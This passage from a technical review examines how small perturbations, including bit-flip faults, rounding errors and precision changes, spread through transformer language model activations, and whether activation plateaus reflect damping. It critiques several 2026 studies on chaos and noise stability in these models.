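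Garg and Beck attribute this growth to greater curvature in the failed cases. Curvature alone would make both departures grow with the square of the distance, so their ratio would stay constant. A growing ratio suggests a more abrupt change, such as the failed cases crossing a plateau boundary. They argue that the failed activations' larger displacement cannot be the reason, but a larger displacement would make crossing a boundary easier.

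After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the 10-layer model could tolerate 90 per cent corruption, up from 40 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. Its response along the corruption directions also became more linear. So training can make a model more robust without giving its response the flat and steep stretches of a plateau.

### Flipped bits

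Hardware faults are disturbances that nobody designed to resemble a feature or a word. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulated them by flipping single bits in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tasks. Some flips altered an activation once, and others altered a weight.

To test whether the depth of a fault matters, Huang and colleagues flipped a bit in one transformer block at a time while the model generated the first token of its answer. Phi-3.5-mini normally scores 85.20 per cent on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It scored between 81.26 and 82.21 with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16 and 80.39 with a fault in any of the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers can correct faults in the early and middle layers, but that too few layers remain to correct faults in the last few.

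However, the difference between early and late faults is small. Early faults lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points and late ones by 4.8 to 5.0, so most of the damage does not depend on depth. The model still answered most questions correctly after a fault in the last block, where hardly any layers remain to correct it. The extra robustness to early faults could also arise without active correction, because activations are usually smaller in early layers. Flipping the same bit there tends to cause a smaller absolute change, which dilution then weakens further.

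Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a fault can alter every late activation without changing which answer has the highest logit. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Phi's accuracy under faults on ARC from 78.46 to 81.76 per cent, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. The examples may help later layers correct the fault, or they may just give the right answer a larger logit lead.

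Bit flips vary enormously in size. The models stored their numbers in a 16-bit format with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Flipping different bits of the number 0.5 gives:

| Flipped bit | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Smallest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| 9 | Largest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 10 | Smallest exponent bit | 1 |
| 14 | Largest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 15 | Sign | −0.5 |

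On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping bit 14 while Phi processed the prompt reduced its accuracy from 84.0 to 62.8 per cent. If all 16 bits were equally likely to flip, this bit alone would lower the average by 1.3 points, which matches the whole loss Huang and colleagues measured for activation faults at this stage. This match may be partly chance, because flipping other bits gave scores from 80.5 to 92.9 per cent, some well above the fault-free score. This much variation also makes the one- or two-point difference between early and late blocks less convincing.

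The average loss may therefore come mainly from a few very large perturbations, while most flips barely affect the answers. The small flips would be useful for studying plateaus. An experimenter could flip only low-order fraction bits and measure the distance between the faulty and fault-free activations after every block. If later layers correct such errors, the distance should shrink. However, low-bit flips are about as small as ordinary rounding errors, which can grow from layer to layer.

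## When small perturbations grow

Several papers report that tiny perturbations, such as rounding errors, grow enormously on their way to the output, and some call language models chaotic. Most of this growth is compatible with damping, because it either starts from perturbations far smaller than those in the plateau experiments or builds up over many generated tokens. A few results are harder to reconcile with damping.

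### Gains of a million

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved an embedding $x$ a distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit direction $v$ and calculated the gain

$$D(\varepsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|}{\varepsilon}$$

where $f$ is the final activation that the unembedding reads. Most of their directions came from a singular value decomposition of the model's Jacobian, which ranks directions by their gain for an infinitesimal change. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the first direction has a gain of 615, the 50th a gain of 31 and the last a gain close to zero. With those values, a random direction must have a typical gain between about 12 and 53.

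In Llama, the gains broadly followed this ranking at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but the ranking largely disappeared at $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$. At that size, perturbations along singular directions, single coordinates and a random direction all grew similarly, and the gains became very large in later layers.

Rounding explains the change, because the main experiments used 32-bit numbers. These keep about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about $10^{-9}$ apart. A perturbation of length $10^{-10}$ spread over 4,096 entries changes each by about $1.6\times10^{-12}$. An entry of 0.01 therefore rounds back to its old value, and only entries smaller than about 0.00003 change at all. If the entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, about ten of the 4,096 change.

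If the perturbation changes no entry in the activations, the output is bit-for-bit identical. If it changes a few, sums in the following layers round differently, and the new rounding errors soon exceed the perturbation itself. The size of these errors depends on the number format and the activations, and hardly at all on the perturbation's direction.

A simple model shows what this does to the gain. Let $g$ be the gain in exact arithmetic and $r$ the output difference due to rounding. If the two contributions are unrelated, they add in squares:

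$$D \approx \sqrt{g^2 + (r/\varepsilon)^2}$$

With $r = 0.0001$, a sensitive direction ($g = 600$) and a less sensitive one ($g = 30$) give the following values.

| Perturbation ε | Gain, g = 600 | Gain, g = 30 | Output change, g = 600 | Output change, g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 600 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 104 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
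| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The gain reaches a million only because the divisor is so small, and the output change is never larger than in the first row.

Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny steps and divided each change in the final activation by the step size. For Llama on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the mean ratio was 3.8 million and the median was zero, because most steps changed nothing and a few caused a jump. Yet the reported maximum drift over the sweep was only 0.0001. A normalised activation with 4,096 entries has a length of 64 before the learned scales, so this drift is about two millionths of that length. The largest drift for any combination of model and dataset was 0.015, or about 0.02 per cent.

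Averaging confirms that rounding inflates the gain. For the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a gain above 900. When Islam and colleagues added random noise of size $10^{-9}$ and averaged 100 runs, the estimate settled near 600, close to the exact value of 615. The transition also moved to larger perturbations in the 16-bit format BF16 and to much smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic. They conclude that more precision only shifts the unstable range. But the range keeps shrinking as precision increases, so it is a property of the arithmetic, not of the function the model learned.

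The flat stretches in these experiments are not activation plateaus either. They end at a perturbation of about $10^{-10}$ along all 4,096 singular directions, whereas the plateau in GPT-2 small extends to a length of about 38. (The paper's text says that their width varies by four orders of magnitude with the angle, but the widths it lists, from $1.8\times10^{-11}$ to $7.0\times10^{-11}$, differ by a factor of four.)

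Errors in an ordinary low-precision run are larger, because every layer adds its own. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) derives an upper bound on the total error, in which each layer's error can grow by a factor of $1+\rho_k$ in every later block $k$, where $\rho_k$ is the largest gain of that block's own output, without the skip connection. The bound ignores cancellation, so if twelve blocks each added $-0.5$ times the perturbation, it would allow 130-fold growth, although the perturbation would actually shrink to 0.02 per cent of its original size. In Baek's experiments on GPT-2, the final activations typically differed from a 32-bit reference by about 0.1 per cent of their length.

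### Stretching from layer to layer

Rounding cannot explain all growth. *Chaos in reason* calculates exact Jacobians for the parts of each block in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 blocks. In every block, both the attention layer and the MLP layer enlarged perturbations of their input in at least one direction. The MLP layers also enlarged perturbations on average over all directions, except in the first few blocks. Results for Phi-4-mini were similar.

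Attention can enlarge a perturbation because the perturbation changes the attention weights as well as the information they mix. If the weights stayed fixed, the output change would be a weighted average of the changes at the attended tokens, multiplied by fixed matrices. But changes in the attention scores can also shift attention to a token with very different content. This effect vanishes when a head attends to only one token, but the heads in this model spread their attention too widely for that.

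The researchers identify normalisation as the main influence opposing growth. It divides the activation by its scale, which matters when interpreting the MLP result. If the entries of the residual stream have a root mean square of 5, normalisation divides a perturbation by 5 before it reaches the MLP. An MLP layer that doubles this normalised perturbation then writes a change 0.4 times as long as the original perturbation in the stream. Whether the stream's perturbation grows depends on the direction of that change. A large Jacobian for one layer therefore doesn't establish growth in the whole model.

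The same study also followed finite perturbations through complete blocks. Their length grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the model and fell in the last layers. In the middle layers, their length was proportional to their initial length (fitted exponent 0.993 ± 0.007), down to a floor set by 16-bit rounding.

There can still be a plateau when the response is proportional to small perturbations, since the late activations of GPT-2 small also responded linearly before the steep rise. The early growth is harder to interpret because the norm of the residual stream usually grows too, so the perturbation may still shrink relative to it. The experiment also didn't compare real activations with artificial ones, so it doesn't show whether real ones are unusually robust.

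Dynamical systems theory summarises such growth with a *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. Over $L$ layers, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{\|\delta_L\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

Tenfold growth over 28 layers gives a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.08 per layer. A positive exponent is a standard sign of chaos, but it is defined for systems that run indefinitely. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so only finite-time versions of the exponent apply.

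Farid found that training makes individual layers of Pythia models stretch perturbations more. The directions that successive layers stretch also become less aligned, so this need not conflict with the finding that plateaus appear during training. Suppose two layers each multiply one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 0.5. If both stretch the same direction, perturbations in that direction grow by a factor of 9. If the second layer stretches the direction that the first shrank, every perturbation grows by a factor of only 1.5. Less alignment can therefore keep overall growth modest even when each layer stretches more, but damping would also require enough shrinkage.

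### How one token separates two texts

During generation, the model adds its chosen token to the text and runs again. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest logit. This choice can turn a tiny difference into a large one, no matter how well each forward pass damps perturbations.

Suppose the layers reduce a perturbation a hundredfold, so that it changes the gap between the top two logits by 0.0001 instead of 0.01. If the gap was only 0.00001, the top token can still change. The model might then write "however" instead of "therefore", and the input for later tokens differs by a whole word, which is no longer a small perturbation. A long text is likely to contain such a near-tie. If the perturbation reverses the choice at 0.2 per cent of tokens, the chance of at least one reversal in 500 tokens is 63 per cent.

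Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* by running the same models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Across six models and three benchmarks, the two formats produced different texts for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts. TinyLlama's answers diverged on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied at the point of divergence. In matched cases where the texts agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.9. Exact ties are common because BF16 stores so few digits that logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 0.125.

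The error accumulated over TinyLlama's 22 layers was similar for tokens that changed and tokens that didn't. Du and colleagues then recomputed the logits in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the logit gap was below 0.001, which raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The size of the logit gap therefore matters more here than any unusual growth of error inside the model, though recomputing the logits failed for large batches, where errors from the layers dominated.

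Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same result. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in both formats only 26 per cent of the time, but the programs passed or failed alike in 98 per cent of cases. Outputs can also diverge when the format stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that results varied most in BF16 and hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

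*Chaos in reason* uses Lyapunov exponents to measure this kind of separation from one generated token to the next. The researchers slightly perturbed a prompt's embeddings, generated text greedily and compared the two runs' final-layer activations over windows of 16 tokens. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the runs began with identical tokens and their activations often moved closer together, giving a negative exponent. When a token first differed, the distance jumped and the exponent became positive. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers reported no reliable overall exponent and used the time until the first different token instead.

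The two runs converge at first because they produce the same tokens. As long as they do, each step starts from the same embedding in both runs, which erases any difference in the newest activation. The perturbation survives only in the stored information about earlier tokens, which affects later tokens through attention.

The researchers tested the role of attention by limiting how many tokens back the model could look. With a window of one token, the texts never diverged. With other very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. At intermediate sizes, the texts stayed identical because matching tokens filled the window before the model chose a different token. With large windows, the perturbed prompt stayed in the window and the texts diverged later.

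Rounding may have contributed to these results too. The initial perturbations had a length of 0.00035 or 0.0004. A perturbation of length 0.0004 spread evenly over a 60-token prompt changes each entry by about 0.0000013, and in FP16 any entry above 0.004 would round back to its old value. Repeating the experiment in 64-bit arithmetic would show how much of the divergence comes from the model's response to the intended perturbation.

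Choosing a token can also hide growth, so text can look regular while the activations behind it behave chaotically. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that receives a blend of token embeddings at each step instead of one chosen token. In one steered run, nearby trajectories separated at a rate of 0.091 per step, which doubles a small difference about every eight steps, but the most probable tokens kept repeating the same seven-token cycle.

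### What decays in the noise-stability theory

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, asked how noise affects a network when it reaches all inputs at once. They start with a random input $X$ and a noisy copy $Y$ whose correlation with $X$ is $\rho$, and define the noise stability of a function $f$ as the average of $f(X)f(Y)$. A robust function has high stability relative to the average of $f(X)^2$. For a ReLU with normally distributed inputs, they prove that the stability is

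$$s(\rho) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big)$$

To model a deep network, they feed $s(\rho)$ back into the formula as the next layer's correlation. The value settles at about 0.2, which they call "weak dampening". However, the decay is in the stability, an unnormalised measure of agreement between the clean and noisy outputs, rather than in the noise.

The formula gives $s(1) = 0.5$, so one layer halves the value even when the two inputs are identical and there is no noise to damp. This happens because a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which halves the average square. Applying the formula repeatedly gives about the same limit for identical inputs as for unrelated ones, so the limit contains no information about noise.

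Dividing by the average square of the output corrects for this shrinkage and gives the cosine similarity between the outputs of a wide random layer.

| Input correlation ρ | Stability s(ρ) | Cosine similarity of outputs | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine similarity rises from input to output. This could be because the layer damps the noise, but also because ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes even the outputs of unrelated inputs partly similar. The last column removes this shared average, and the similarity there falls. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a ReLU layer damps noise.

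When Haris and colleagues added attention layers that shrink their inputs, the stability fell to zero, which they attribute to shrinking outputs. Their theory leaves out layer normalisation and skip connections. Because skip connections carry a perturbation forward in a real transformer, the results neither support nor contradict the plateau experiments.

### Comparing the sizes and settings

| Perturbation and setting | Response | Relation to damping |
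|---|---|---|
| About 10⁻¹⁰, 32-bit, one forward pass | Nothing, or a tiny jump with a huge gain | Compatible, since rounding dominates |
| Small but above the rounding floor, one forward pass | Proportional, with growth in early layers and shrinkage in the last | Unclear without a comparison activation |
| Rotation within an activation plateau, one forward pass | Small compared with the change at the boundary | Damping |
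| Rotation across a plateau boundary, one forward pass | Steep increase | Compatible, since damping has a limited range |
| Any disturbance that changes a token, generation | The texts separate | Compatible with damping in every pass |

The results on direction are also compatible. Perturbations in contrastive directions leave a plateau sooner than those in random directions, at rotations of tens of degrees, and Islam and colleagues found a strong dependence on direction at a size of 0.1. Direction stops mattering only where rounding errors are larger than the model's response to the perturbation. Higher precision lowers the perturbation size at which this happens, but it should barely affect a plateau tens of degrees wide.

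Results conflict most clearly for perturbations well above the rounding floor. In Vardhan and Teja's experiments, rotations of a few degrees did substantial damage in Pythia-410M, whereas other models have plateaus where much larger rotations have little effect. The difference could come from the model or from their harsher method, which perturbed every token at several layers.

The early growth in *Chaos in reason* poses a similar problem, because that study perturbed embeddings by tiny amounts, whereas the plateau experiments rotated activations after the first layers. An experimenter could connect the two by running one model in 64-bit arithmetic and increasing a perturbation from a millionth of the activation's length to a full rotation. If the plateau reflects damping, the gain for the smallest perturbations should already be lower around real activations than around matched random ones,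 and it should rise sharply at the plateau's boundary. If the gain is equally high around both, the plateau may look flat only because the change at its boundary is so large.
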